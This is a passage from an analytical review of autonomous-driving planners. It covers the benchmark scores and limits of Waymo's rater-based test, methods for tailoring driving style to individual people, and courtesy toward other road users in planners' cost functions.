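In *RAP*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored higher than Poutine with a planner trained on more kinds of situations. They redrew recorded traffic as simple boxes and lines, which takes much less computation than rendering realistic images, and used these drawings to train the planner to recover after drifting off course.

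The planner in *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names a manoeuvre, such as "accelerate, go straight", before drawing the trajectory. Reinforcement learning on the 479 rated scenes raised one version's rater score from 7.804 to 8.005. But rewarding the rater score alone reduced how often the trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre, from 91.3% of cases to 88.5%. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match rate to 98.8%. The ratings don't reward this consistency, so anyone who wants to use a planner's stated decisions to explain its driving would need the extra reward.

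Two newer planners have higher scores. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) builds on an existing planner, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. Seo and Joa left the planner unchanged and used 120 rated scenes to train a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning steers each step of the plan. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) closely examines the parts of the camera images along each candidate path before ranking the candidates.

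| Planner | Published | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | June 2025 | 7.986 |
| RAP | October 2025 | 8.043 |
| DriveMA, larger version | May 2026 | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | October 2026 | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | 8.110 |

After 16 months, the best result is 0.149 points above Poutine's, about a seventh of the smallest deduction a rater can make. The usable range of scores is narrow, since general-purpose vision-language models with no driving training already score 5.4 to 5.6 on the validation scenes. If scores for individual scenes have a standard deviation of about 2, which is a guess, the average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two planners on the same scenes reduces that uncertainty somewhat, but a lead of 0.025 is still weak evidence that one planner is better.

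Repeated testing adds to the problem. Waymo allows six submissions every 30 days, and Zheng and colleagues compare at least eight versions of their planner on what appears to be the hidden test. The highest score will be partly due to luck.

Averages also hide which scenes planners handle poorly. DriveMA's larger version scores higher than the smaller one overall but lower on Spotlight, a set of hand-picked difficult scenes (7.169 against 7.251).

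### The score of the recorded drive

Rowe and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both report that the recorded drive scores 8.13 on the validation scenes. Several planners now score around that level, but this doesn't by itself show that they drive as well as a person in rare situations.

The 8.13 isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores because it comes from the validation scenes, while the leaderboard uses the test scenes, which seem to be harder. Before any training on ratings, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the test scenes. The recorded driver also wasn't always a person. Lu and colleagues call the recording "human-driven", but Xu and colleagues say the segments come from a mixture of autonomous and manual driving.

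Raters scored trajectories from a motion-prediction model, and the recorded drive, like any other plan, gets credit for being close to one of them. A safe drive can therefore lose points if it isn't close to any of the rated trajectories.

Seo and Joa's results come closest to a like-for-like comparison. Their unchanged Alpamayo planner scored 8.236 on 358 of the validation scenes, before the controller learned anything from Waymo's ratings. This is higher than the recorded drive's score on the full set, which shows that a planner can match the raters' chosen manoeuvres slightly better than the recording does. But the recorded car had to drive through the scene, while the planner only had to plot a path for the next five seconds.

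### When the reward is also the test

Most of these planners learn from the same 479 validation scenes, the only ones with public ratings. GGDriver does too, since the part of it that ranks trajectories trains on the Rater Feedback Score, although Sun, Li and colleagues describe the planner as pure imitation learning.

This breaks no rule, because Waymo lets participants use the validation set. Xu and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own score as the reward, noting that Poutine gained much more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA, a planner whose reward was based on distance error. The hidden test protects against a planner that has merely memorized the 479 scenes, but it uses the same formula, so a planner that has learned the formula's weaknesses can still exploit them.

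Lu and colleagues, working mainly at the carmaker Li Auto, identified two such weaknesses. The formula checks a plan's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the plan can stray at other times without penalty. And because the formula takes the best result from the three rated trajectories, a planner can learn to match whichever highly rated one is easiest. For training, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average of the three and checked the position every second. On 100 scenes held out of training, the best score rose from 7.990 with the original reward to 8.211. Most of the improvement came from replacing the maximum, since checking the position more often didn't help on its own.

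In one version of the training, the planner overfit, and its score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while its score on the held-out scenes fell. In the successful version, the score still rose less on the held-out scenes (by 0.515) than on the full set of 438 scenes (by 1.262), most of which the planner had trained on.

Lack of variety was another obstacle. A planner that has learned from one recorded drive per scene tends to keep proposing the same manoeuvre, so its proposals get similar scores and GRPO has little to compare. Lu and colleagues drew 128 proposals per scene from each of four such planners, and even the best proposals averaged less than the recorded drive's 8.13. When they made their own planner propose trajectories for eight different manoeuvres, including turning, braking and changing lanes, the best of 128 averaged 9.14. That figure relies on using the ratings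 to select the best proposal, which a car on the road can't do. But it shows that the planner could propose the kind of driving the raters preferred, and that selecting it was harder than proposing it.

### Unnamed raters and cities

Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts, but don't report how many there were, where they drive or how often two of them agreed on a rating. A single rating from 0 to 10 doesn't show how much raters disagree, whereas the Reasonable Crowd's many answers per pair did. If two raters would often differ by a point on the same trajectory, their disagreement is far larger than the differences in score between competing planners.

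The cities have code letters instead of names for confidentiality, so an authority can't find out whether its own streets are represented. It also can't find out whether the raters knew the local rules when they deducted points for legality. Most recordings come from three of the cities, and some cities appear only in the test set, which Xu and colleagues consider important for measuring how well planners generalize.

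Where a planner's training data was recorded may affect its score less than expected. Rowe and colleagues trained one version of their planner only on driving in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation scenes, compared with 7.95 for a version trained only on Waymo's recordings. Either good driving in an emergency is much the same everywhere, or the trust regions are too wide for local differences to affect the score.

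## Driving models fitted to individual tastes

Waymo's raters judge every trajectory by one standard, so a planner trained on their scores drives the same way for everyone. Other researchers want the car to suit each person, and have to choose whether to match how that person drives, what they say they want, or what they like as a passenger.

A person's own driving style can differ from the style they prefer in an autonomous vehicle, as it did for many of the students whom Basu and colleagues tested. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of rural roads, participants rated a replay of their own driving significantly lower than a general passive style.

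In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) compared how 24 people drove with how they rated being driven. Participants answered questionnaires about their driving, drove on a simulated highway in light traffic, and then rode with a controller that copied their driving. They also rode with more cautious and more aggressive versions of the copy. More than 25% preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version, and self-described fast drivers the aggressive one. The researchers tested many such correlations on few people, so some are probably due to chance. The split in preferences is more useful because it suggests that no single correction to a copy would suit everyone.

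### Takeovers as feedback

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a system that the carmaker Li Auto developed with Chinese universities. Its human feedback starts with takeovers, when a person takes control back from the automated system. The researchers sorted these into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", which helped them find situations where style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Software then picked the frames in which the driver's choice becomes visible, and people checked a random sample. The researchers had first tried labelling everything by hand but found it inefficient.

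The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, compared with 487,812 clips in the largest set of ordinary driving used for earlier training. A takeover is good evidence of dissatisfaction, because the person was in the car and cared enough to act. But someone who finds the car slightly timid and doesn't take over adds no data. TrajHF also learns one style from all the clips, so it can make the car drive aggressively but can't adapt to what each driver means by aggressive.

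The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a four-second trajectory remains. Different noise produces different trajectories. During fine-tuning, the planner proposes eight for each scene, and each earns

reward = −0.5 × (average position error) − 0.5 × (end-point error)

Both errors measure the distance from what the aggressive human driver did, and small errors count for relatively less. GRPO, the method used to train Poutine, then makes the proposals with above-average rewards more likely.

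Li and colleagues define their problem in terms of trajectories ranked by people, but this reward uses no rankings and instead trains the planner to imitate a selected set of drives. Distance from the recorded drive is also a poor guide to style. Suppose the recorded driver passes a cyclist and ends up 40 metres down the road, with the cyclist at 36 metres. A plan that overtakes faster and reaches 50 metres has an end-point error of 10 metres. A plan that stays behind the cyclist and reaches 32 metres has an error of only 8 metres, so it scores better on that half of the reward. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to distance measures when explaining why they used human judges for testing, yet they kept distance as the training reward.

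### How far the tuned planner moves

To keep the planner near ordinary driving, the researchers added a behaviour-cloning term. A frozen copy of the original planner proposes trajectories, and training penalizes the tuned planner for giving them low probability. With a weight of 0.1 on this term, the tuned planner's proposals stayed as varied as the original's (0.360 on the paper's diversity measure). The main results use a weight of 0.001. At that weight, diversity fell to 0.255, close to the 0.249 measured without the term, so the term restrains the planner very little. The short fine-tuning, 10 passes through the data after 200 in the original training, probably does more to keep the planner near ordinary driving, but neither is a safety rule.

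| Planner | Mean error, ordinary scenes | Mean error, aggressive scenes | Error of best proposal, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.04 m | 1.49 m | 0.37 m |
| Further imitation of the aggressive clips | 1.23 m | 1.25 m | 0.69 m |
| Reinforcement learning (TrajHF) | 0.91 m | 1.12 m | 0.58 m |

Surprisingly, reinforcement learning on aggressive clips also reduced the mean error in ordinary scenes, probably because the tuned planner makes fewer unusual proposals. But the tuned planner is also less likely to propose something very close to what the driver did (last column), so the lower mean is weak evidence that it kept its ordinary driving skills.

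Five professional annotators then compared plans from 199 clips in which the original planner had clearly missed the intended style. They judged which plan better fitted the aggressive style, without knowing which planner had produced it. They rated TrajHF's plan at least as good as the original's about 75% of the time, compared with 65% for further imitation. Ties count in TrajHF's favour, so a planner identical to the original could score 100%. The results show that TrajHF made the planner more aggressive, but not that passengers would prefer its driving.

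### What a PDMS of 93.95 leaves out

TrajHF's best-known result is its PDMS of 93.95 on the NAVSIM benchmark, where the next-best planner in the paper's comparison scored 91.3. The score is good evidence for the network and for the selection step, which chose one of 100 candidates generated for each scene. It is weak evidence about the style tuning, although Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that TrajHF respects the basic constraints of driving while matching an aggressive style. They trained the benchmark version without Li Auto's ordinary driving data to keep the comparison fair, and they describe no tuning on the aggressive clips for it either.

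PDMS cannot measure driving style, because it applies the same weights and comfort limits whatever kind of driving the passenger wants. *PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that follows a written description of the passenger, and compares three networks for reading the text. The version with the highest PDMS (62.0) followed the description less closely than one that scored 57.7. It missed the intended trajectories by 4.72 metres on average, compared with 2.39 metres for the other.

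*StyleDrive* (2025) introduced a benchmark of real driving scenes labelled aggressive, normal or conservative, with a version of PDMS adjusted for the intended style. The benchmark can test whether a planner drives in a given style, but someone still has to choose the right style for each passenger. *StyleDrive* describes inferring a user's style from long-term records as an open challenge.

### Profiles and requests

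In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to infer a person's lasting habits from a questionnaire. Thirty people answered questions about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. One network converts the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for stretches of driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they come from the same person and dissimilar when they don't. Reinforcement learning then rewards the planner for driving as that person did. A new user only has to fill in the questionnaire.

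The researchers aligned the planner with 25 of the drivers and tested it on the other five. They grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and checked whether the planner's drives fell into the right group. For two of the five test drivers, 83% of the drives did, compared with 25% and 33% for an earlier method. This is promising, but matching a driver's group is easier than matching the individual driver. With only 25 people to learn from, the network may also be relying on crude links between driving and background.

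Ten evaluators rated how similar the planner's drives were to the drivers' own recordings, and the averages for the two new drivers were 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Both tests measure how a person drives, not whether that person would want to be a passenger in a car that drives the same way.

*Drive My Way* also accepts requests in ordinary language for the trip at hand. Each request changes the reward:

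reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed, and comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 proposed the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each request and scenario, within preset bounds, and experts reviewed them. A passenger who is running late gets a higher speed and a smaller safety margin. These settings reflect what GPT-5 and the experts think the passenger means, but the passenger might have wanted a faster trip without driving closer to other cars.

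The planner's efficiency score was 19% higher with aggressive requests than with conservative ones, compared with a 6% difference for a planner that used fixed style labels. But aggressive requests also led to about four more failures per 100 routes, with a success rate of 67.4% compared with 71.6% for conservative requests. An authority would therefore need results for the most aggressive setting, since an average over settings would hide this difference.

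Five evaluators watched clips and rated how well the driving matched each request, from 0 to 10. Their ratings for *Drive My Way* in emergency-braking scenes look reassuring on average:

| Evaluator | Conservative | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Average | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

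Evaluators 1 and 4 gave their highest ratings to conservative driving, 2 and 5 to aggressive driving, and 3 to neutral driving. Each ranked the styles in the same order in all four kinds of scenario and for all three planners. If they had been judging only how well the driving matched the request, their rankings should have varied with the planner. They were probably also rating how much they liked the driving, especially since the criteria included comfort and perceived safety.

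### A slider for aggressiveness

In *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the driver sets the style on a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The planner learns what the slider means from pairs of recorded actions, using the Bradley–Terry model. A formula, not a person, ranks the two actions in each pair by aggressiveness, adding points for speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the formula also adds points for being close to it and for straying from the lane line. The drivers who supplied the recordings varied their style on instruction, so some of the driving is acted.

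A slider could suit people who want the car to drive differently from how they drive, because they can adjust it during the ride until they are comfortable. Liu and colleagues did not test this with passengers. They used STAGE's own style estimate to assign slider values to human drives, gave the planner those values, and then scored the results with the same estimate, so a good score shows that the planner follows the estimate but not that people agree with it.

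STAGE completed an average of 92% of the distance in 20 random scenarios, compared with 79% for a planner with three fixed styles. Results varied so much between scenarios that this lead could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same slider value can feel different in different situations. It might mean full acceleration from a standing start but a slow turn at an intersection, so a driver might have to keep adjusting the slider.

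### Measuring resemblance to one driver

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a planner can match a particular person's driving. Fifty people drove four simulated routes of about a kilometre each. They repeated two of the routes eight times and the others twice, so the researchers could see how much each person's driving varied from one drive to the next.

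The style measure describes driving with ten indicators. The candidates included time to collision, lane changes per kilometre and forward acceleration, and the researchers kept the ten that varied most between drivers. These make people easy to tell apart, but passengers may care more about something else. The measure then compares two sets of drives, X and Y:

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

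score = 1 / (1 + MMD)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the average similarity is 0.9 both within each set and between the two sets, MMD is 0 and the score is 1. If the average similarity between the sets drops to 0.8 and nothing else changes, MMD² is 0.2 and the score is 0.69. With the usual similarity function, which runs from 0 to 1, the score can't fall below about 0.41, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at 0.

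Dong and colleagues used this score to compare several ways of fitting a planner to the same drivers. The reference values in the first three rows come from elsewhere in the paper.

| Comparison with a driver's own drives | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| The same person's other drives | 0.941 |
| Another person's drives | 0.681 |
| Planner before personalization | 0.665 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.659 |
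| Training directly on style indicators | 0.669 |
| Preference learning | 0.680 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.681 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 0.706 |

Their method trains a network to estimate the ten indicators from a trajectory and a map of the scene. It then adjusts only the last part of the planner so that the planned trajectories have the same indicators as the driver's. The method has the highest score in the comparison, but its average in the paper's main results is 0.680, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At 0.680, the method is no longer ahead of preference learning and behaviour cloning.

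Even at 0.706, the personalized planner resembles its driver only slightly more than another person does. Part of the gap may come from behaviors that all versions of the planner share and no human shows, which would lower the score even if the planner had learned something specific to its driver. In the main results, personalization made the planner more like its driver for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse.

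The comparison doesn't show whether preference learning works, because the main paper doesn't describe whose preferences were used, and the score is higher the more the driving resembles the person's own. If preference learning correctly found that a fast driver wants a calmer car, its score would fall.

Dong and colleagues also ran a preference study with 50 participants. On one route, participants chose the personalized drive 76% of the time over the one by the original planner, and on the other route 72% of the time. The researchers take this as support for their style measure. However, the personalized planner also drove better, scoring 70.1 in the simulator against 58.2, and people may have chosen it for that reason. A comparison with a planner fitted to somebody else would have separated the two explanations. The main paper also doesn't make clear whether participants were judging resemblance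 to a driver or choosing the drive they liked.

### From timid to aggressive

TrajHF learned only aggressive driving, STAGE has one slider for aggressiveness, and the requests in *Drive My Way* fall into three styles along the same scale. A single scale makes styles easy to label and control, but it combines traits that people may want separately. STAGE's formula gives points for both speed and closeness to other vehicles, so its slider has no obvious setting for someone who likes to drive fast with a long gap ahead.

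Schrum and colleagues found evidence that driving style has dimensions other than aggressiveness. They summarized each driver with three numbers and found the direction in which self-reported aggressiveness increased. Moving in that direction raised speed and the number of lane changes, but had no significant effect on the smallest following gap or the time spent in the left lane. Moving at right angles to it changed both of those measures. These results may be specific to light traffic, where drivers can change lanes instead of following closely.

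Lee and colleagues separate urgency from comfort. A paramedic carrying a critical patient and a firefighter driving to a fire are both in a hurry, but the patient needs a smooth ride. They use three levels of each, which gives nine combinations. GPT-4o-mini generated both the passengers' requests and the parameters of the trajectories, so the dataset contains a language model's predictions of how such passengers want to travel. Thirteen people identified the right combination 86% of the time, but they saw the written request together with the trajectory and may have relied on the text.

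Comfort also had little effect on the error measure. Keeping comfort at its middle level while varying urgency raised the average error only from 2.39 to 2.67 metres. A measure based on position can easily miss harsh braking, as Waymo's score can.

### Several people in one car

None of these studies tested a car carrying passengers with conflicting tastes. *Drive My Way* uses one person's profile, STAGE uses one slider value, and Lee and colleagues expect someone to specify the style once before the drive. In a family car, that person may be the owner, and the other passengers may not share the owner's preferences.

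The five evaluators in *Drive My Way* show how an average can hide such a conflict. If their ratings reflect taste, neutral driving would be a reasonable compromise, since its lowest rating is 8.1, compared with 7.9 for conservative driving and 7.6 for aggressive driving. But it is the favourite style of only one of the five. A compromise is harder to justify when the consequences are unequal, for example when faster cornering saves one passenger a minute and makes another sick.

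## Courtesy to other drivers as a cost the car must count

A driver who has to brake when an automated car merges ahead cannot argue about its driving style, as its passengers can. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) proposed adding that driver's burden to the car's cost function. They observed that automated cars become more aggressive as their planners get better at predicting people. A planner that predicts other drivers will brake to avoid a crash can save time by cutting in front of them. A cost function that covers only the car's own safety, speed and comfort does little to discourage this.

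### The courtesy term

Their planner minimizes this total:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy term

courtesy term = max(0, other driver's cost − baseline cost)

The other driver's cost includes discomfort and lost speed. The baseline is what that cost would have been in an alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. The formula penalizes plans that leave the other driver worse off than the baseline, but gives no credit for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

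Here is a merge with invented costs. If nobody disturbed the other driver, that driver's cost would be 1, which is the baseline.

| Plan | Own cost | Other driver's cost | Courtesy term | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead, small gap | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Merge ahead, larger gap | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Merge behind | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

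With no weight on courtesy, the car leaves the small gap. It leaves the larger gap once λ passes 1/3, and merges behind once λ passes 1.5. In the paper's simulations, the car also left a larger gap as the weight rose, until the other driver no longer had to brake. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind.

### What the other driver could have had

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines, in which the ego vehicle is not on the road, does everything it can to help the other driver, or carries on as before. In a simple merge, all three give the same baseline cost because the other driver would have kept going undisturbed.

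The baselines give different results when another driver wants to turn right and the ego vehicle is approaching from that driver's left. Suppose the other driver's cost is 1 for turning at once and 4 for waiting. The ego vehicle's own cost is 1 for driving on and 3 for slowing down. If the baseline is an absent or fully helpful car, the other driver could have turned at once, so the baseline cost is 1. With λ = 1, driving on then costs 4, including a courtesy cost of 3, while slowing down costs 3, so the ego vehicle gives way. If the baseline is a car that carries on, the other driver would have had to wait anyway, so driving on adds no courtesy cost and the ego vehicle goes first however high λ is. The simulated car made the same choices.

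Sun and colleagues subtract the baseline so that the car isn't penalized for costs it didn't cause. But in any one situation the baseline is a fixed number, so subtracting it from every plan's cost doesn't change how the plans rank. The baseline affects the choice only if some plan would leave the other driver better off than the baseline would. No plan can do that when the baseline is a fully helpful car, so the planner then in effect adds the other driver's whole cost, times λ, to its own.

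None of the baselines accounts for right of way. If the baseline is the road without the autonomous car, a driver who runs a stop sign counts as inconvenienced by anyone crossing legally. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) also uses this baseline, but rewards plans that change the other car's likely behaviour as little as possible, so even a change that the other driver would welcome counts against the plan.

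The car's behaviour also depends on which drivers the formula includes. In one simulation, the ego vehicle has a car behind it and must use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. With a high enough λ, the ego vehicle backs up to block the following car until the oncoming driver has passed. This courtesy inconveniences the driver behind because the formula counts only the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues concede that such behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

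### Looking for courtesy in recorded traffic

To find out whether people drive as if they count this cost, the researchers took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public set of traffic recordings. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two cost functions to 100 of the lane changes. Both had features for speed, comfort, reaching the target lane and closeness to other cars, and one also had the courtesy term. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the function with the courtesy term produced driving that was closer to what the drivers had done and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

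This is reasonable evidence that the courtesy term helps predict human driving, since an extra feature doesn't automatically improve predictions on new data. It is weaker evidence that drivers are motivated by courtesy. Adding the term also changed the other fitted weights. The weight on jerk rose more than a hundredfold, and the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell by a similar factor. Some of the gentler merging may come from those changes. Drivers may also leave a gap to avoid being hit from behind.

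Even if people are courteous, the weight on courtesy that fits their driving may not be right for an automated car. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set it higher, particularly when the car has no passengers.

### Social value orientation

A planner also needs to predict how considerate other drivers will be. For this, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It expresses how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's as an angle φ:

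value = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

At 0° the person is egoistic and ignores the other's reward. At 45° they are prosocial and weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and care only about the other's reward. At −45° they are competitive, so they count the other's loss as a gain.

Suppose a driver can open a gap for a merging car at a cost of 2 to themselves, or keep it closed at a cost of 4 to the merging driver. The formula predicts that the first driver will open the gap if 4 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 27°.

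The angle is closely related to the courtesy weight, since dividing the formula by cos φ leaves a weight of tan φ on the other person's reward. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the angle to set the weight on a courtesy term. It allows angles only from 0° to 45°, which caps λ at 1. In the merge above, a car with that cap would never choose to merge behind.

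Schwarting and colleagues estimate the angle from a driver's motion, using reward functions learned from recorded traffic. For each candidate angle, they calculate how the driver would move if all the drivers were responding as well as possible to each other. The closer this prediction is to the actual motion, the more probable the angle. In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at first, more prosocial when dropping back to open a gap, and egoistic again after closing it. Psychologists use the angle to describe a person, but here it changed within seconds, so it seems to describe the manoeuvre instead.

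The researchers tested the predictions on 92 recorded highway merges.

| Prediction model | Squared position error, relative to the simplest model |
|---|---|
| Other cars are obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all egoistic | 0.947 |
| Drivers respond to one another, best fixed angle | 0.821 |
| Drivers respond to one another, angle updated continuously | 0.753 |

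Most of the 25% improvement came from the angle, and only about 5 percentage points came from modelling the interaction. The 25% is a reduction in squared error, so the typical error in metres fell by only about 13%.

Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but this may be because they were running out of lane. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) raises the more basic objection that some rewards can't be divided into one's own and the other driver's. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so someone who brakes for a merging car may look prosocial while acting to protect themselves.

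### The gaps people accept

Researchers can also measure what drivers do without modelling their motives. In *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, a project of the University of Michigan and Toyota, Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022) measured the gaps in traffic that drivers accept or reject. This is one part of roadmanship, a term from the research organization RAND that means driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to hazards that others create.

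The researchers' software tracked vehicles in public webcam footage and collected more than 5,000 decisions about left turns across oncoming traffic at one intersection in Jackson, Wyoming, and more than 22,000 decisions at roundabouts. At the intersection, the distance to the oncoming car predicted 89.8% of decisions, while the time until it arrived predicted 83.3%. Drivers who crept forward while waiting accepted shorter gaps, but snow and waiting time made no noticeable difference. At roundabouts, time and distance predicted decisions equally well, although Mcity's *Designing AVs to be safe, courteous starts with understanding how people think* (2022), the university's own summary, describes time as more important.

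The researchers think drivers rely on distance at left turns because they can't easily judge the speed of an oncoming car. If so, an autonomous car that copied them would share this limitation. An oncoming car 60 metres away arrives in 5.4 seconds at 40 km/h but in 3.1 seconds at 70 km/h. A driver who judges by distance treats the two cases alike, so the driver of the faster car may have to brake.

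Peng and colleagues hope to make automated cars statistically indistinguishable from human drivers, which would make them predictable but not necessarily courteous. The gap in traffic that a turning driver accepts shows what that driver was willing to do, but it doesn't show whether the oncoming driver minded.

A car that rejects every short gap isn't courteous either. In 2019, companies testing automated cars in California reported 105 crashes over 2.85 million miles. In most of them, a human driver hit the test car from behind or sideswiped it. Peng and colleagues suspect that some of the test cars were too cautious for the traffic around them.

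### Asking the other driver

A few recent experiments have asked people what it is like to share the road with an automated car. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 New York drivers met an automated car at intersections in virtual reality. The car always yielded, never yielded, or adapted to the driver using a network trained on encounters between people. After each encounter, the drivers rated their experience on five-point scales.

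| Compared with the adaptive car | Stress | Relaxation | Hesitance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0.49 higher | 0.55 lower | 0.39 higher |
| Never yields | 0.78 higher | 0.90 lower | No significant difference |

The car that always yielded caused the most hesitance, probably because of how it yielded. It slowed, then crept towards the intersection without stopping, and drivers said they couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One called it "pushy aggressive". In the trial counts from *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), this car still crossed first in 48 of 199 encounters. The experiment therefore shows the drawback of yielding unclearly, and a car that stopped completely might have done better.

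Broaddus and colleagues used the motion data from the same experiment to model how drivers responded. In one scenario, both cars turned left from opposite directions and neither clearly had priority. When the always-yielding car ended up going first, drivers in the model accelerated early, then braked and waited before setting off again. With the other two cars, they held back at first.

The courtesy term would miss much of this because Sun and colleagues' planner assumes that the other driver makes the best possible response to the car's plan. It therefore can't account for the difficulty of not knowing what the car will do.

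Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, studied merging with 20 drivers in a shared virtual-reality simulator. They told the drivers that another participant would always be driving the other car, but in half the trials that car was automated. It used a planner that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016. This was one of the planners whose aggressive driving Sun and colleagues wanted to correct.

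The cars merged in a similar order whether the partner was human or automated. Drivers collided with the automated car 11 times and with each other three times, which the researchers report was not a statistically significant difference. But drivers watched the automated car for longer and felt safe less often after merging with it. Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable or aggressive. The simulator had no mirrors, and the researchers had retuned the planner for it, so the result may not apply to other planners. They didn't test whether a courtesy term would have helped.

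### Whose answers are missing

Most of the judgments that researchers use to train or test planners come from passengers or raters, who aren't the ones inconvenienced by discourtesy. In the merge example, if a passenger notices only the ego vehicle's own cost, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose the small-gap merge over merging behind 98% of the time. The driver behind, judging only by their own cost, would choose the opposite more than 99% of the time. A reward function fitted to such passengers' answers would put no weight on the other driver, however many passengers answered.

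A passenger's comfort can sometimes serve as a proxy for courtesy, but not when the car merges smoothly into a small gap. Studies covered by *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that pedestrians perceived late, abrupt braking as aggressive, and passengers dislike it too.

One reply is that an onlooker can judge both sides, because they see both cars and have no stake in the outcome, whereas the driver behind may exaggerate a small delay. With a λ of 1, an onlooker would prefer merging behind to the small-gap merge 73% of the time, so onlookers' answers would contain at least some information about courtesy.

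However, an onlooker sees only part of the effect on other road users. Someone watching Scarì's merges would have seen cars merging in much the same order as usual, but not that the drivers felt less safe. Onlookers also judge from their own experience of the road, and all the Reasonable Crowd annotators were drivers. Researchers can instead ask cyclists directly, as *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) did. A better test of onlookers would have the passenger, the other road user and an onlooker all rate the same encounter, which none of these experiments did.

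Other drivers can also be wrong about who has priority. Only four of Yang's 50 participants mentioned the formal rule of yielding to the right, and most believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever direction each comes from. Drivers who wrongly expect priority may find a car discourteous when it is only taking its turn.

### Will people exploit a courteous car?

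If drivers know that a car will yield, they may force their way in front of it. Sun and colleagues' model excludes this by assuming that the human driver responds to the car but never tries to influence it. In the merge example with λ = 1, the ego vehicle merges ahead with the larger gap. If the other driver speeds up, raising their own cost for this merge from 3 to 6, the plan's total cost rises from 4 to 7. Merging behind then has the lowest total, at 5, so the driver gains priority by accelerating.

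If the baseline for courtesy is a car that keeps its course, the ego vehicle incurs no courtesy cost for doing the same, which gives it some protection from bullying. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that cars also punish drivers who bully them, an approach that worked in an experiment with human participants. The car would need a reliable way to tell a bully from a driver who has made a mistake.

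Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed residents of US cities where driverless cars operate. Some took advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. But the most common responses included being more cautious and letting the car pass, so exploitation is apparently not the norm. This could change as people get used to the cars. Shirado et al. (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, warn that the give-and-take between drivers could break down once software takes part in their decisions.

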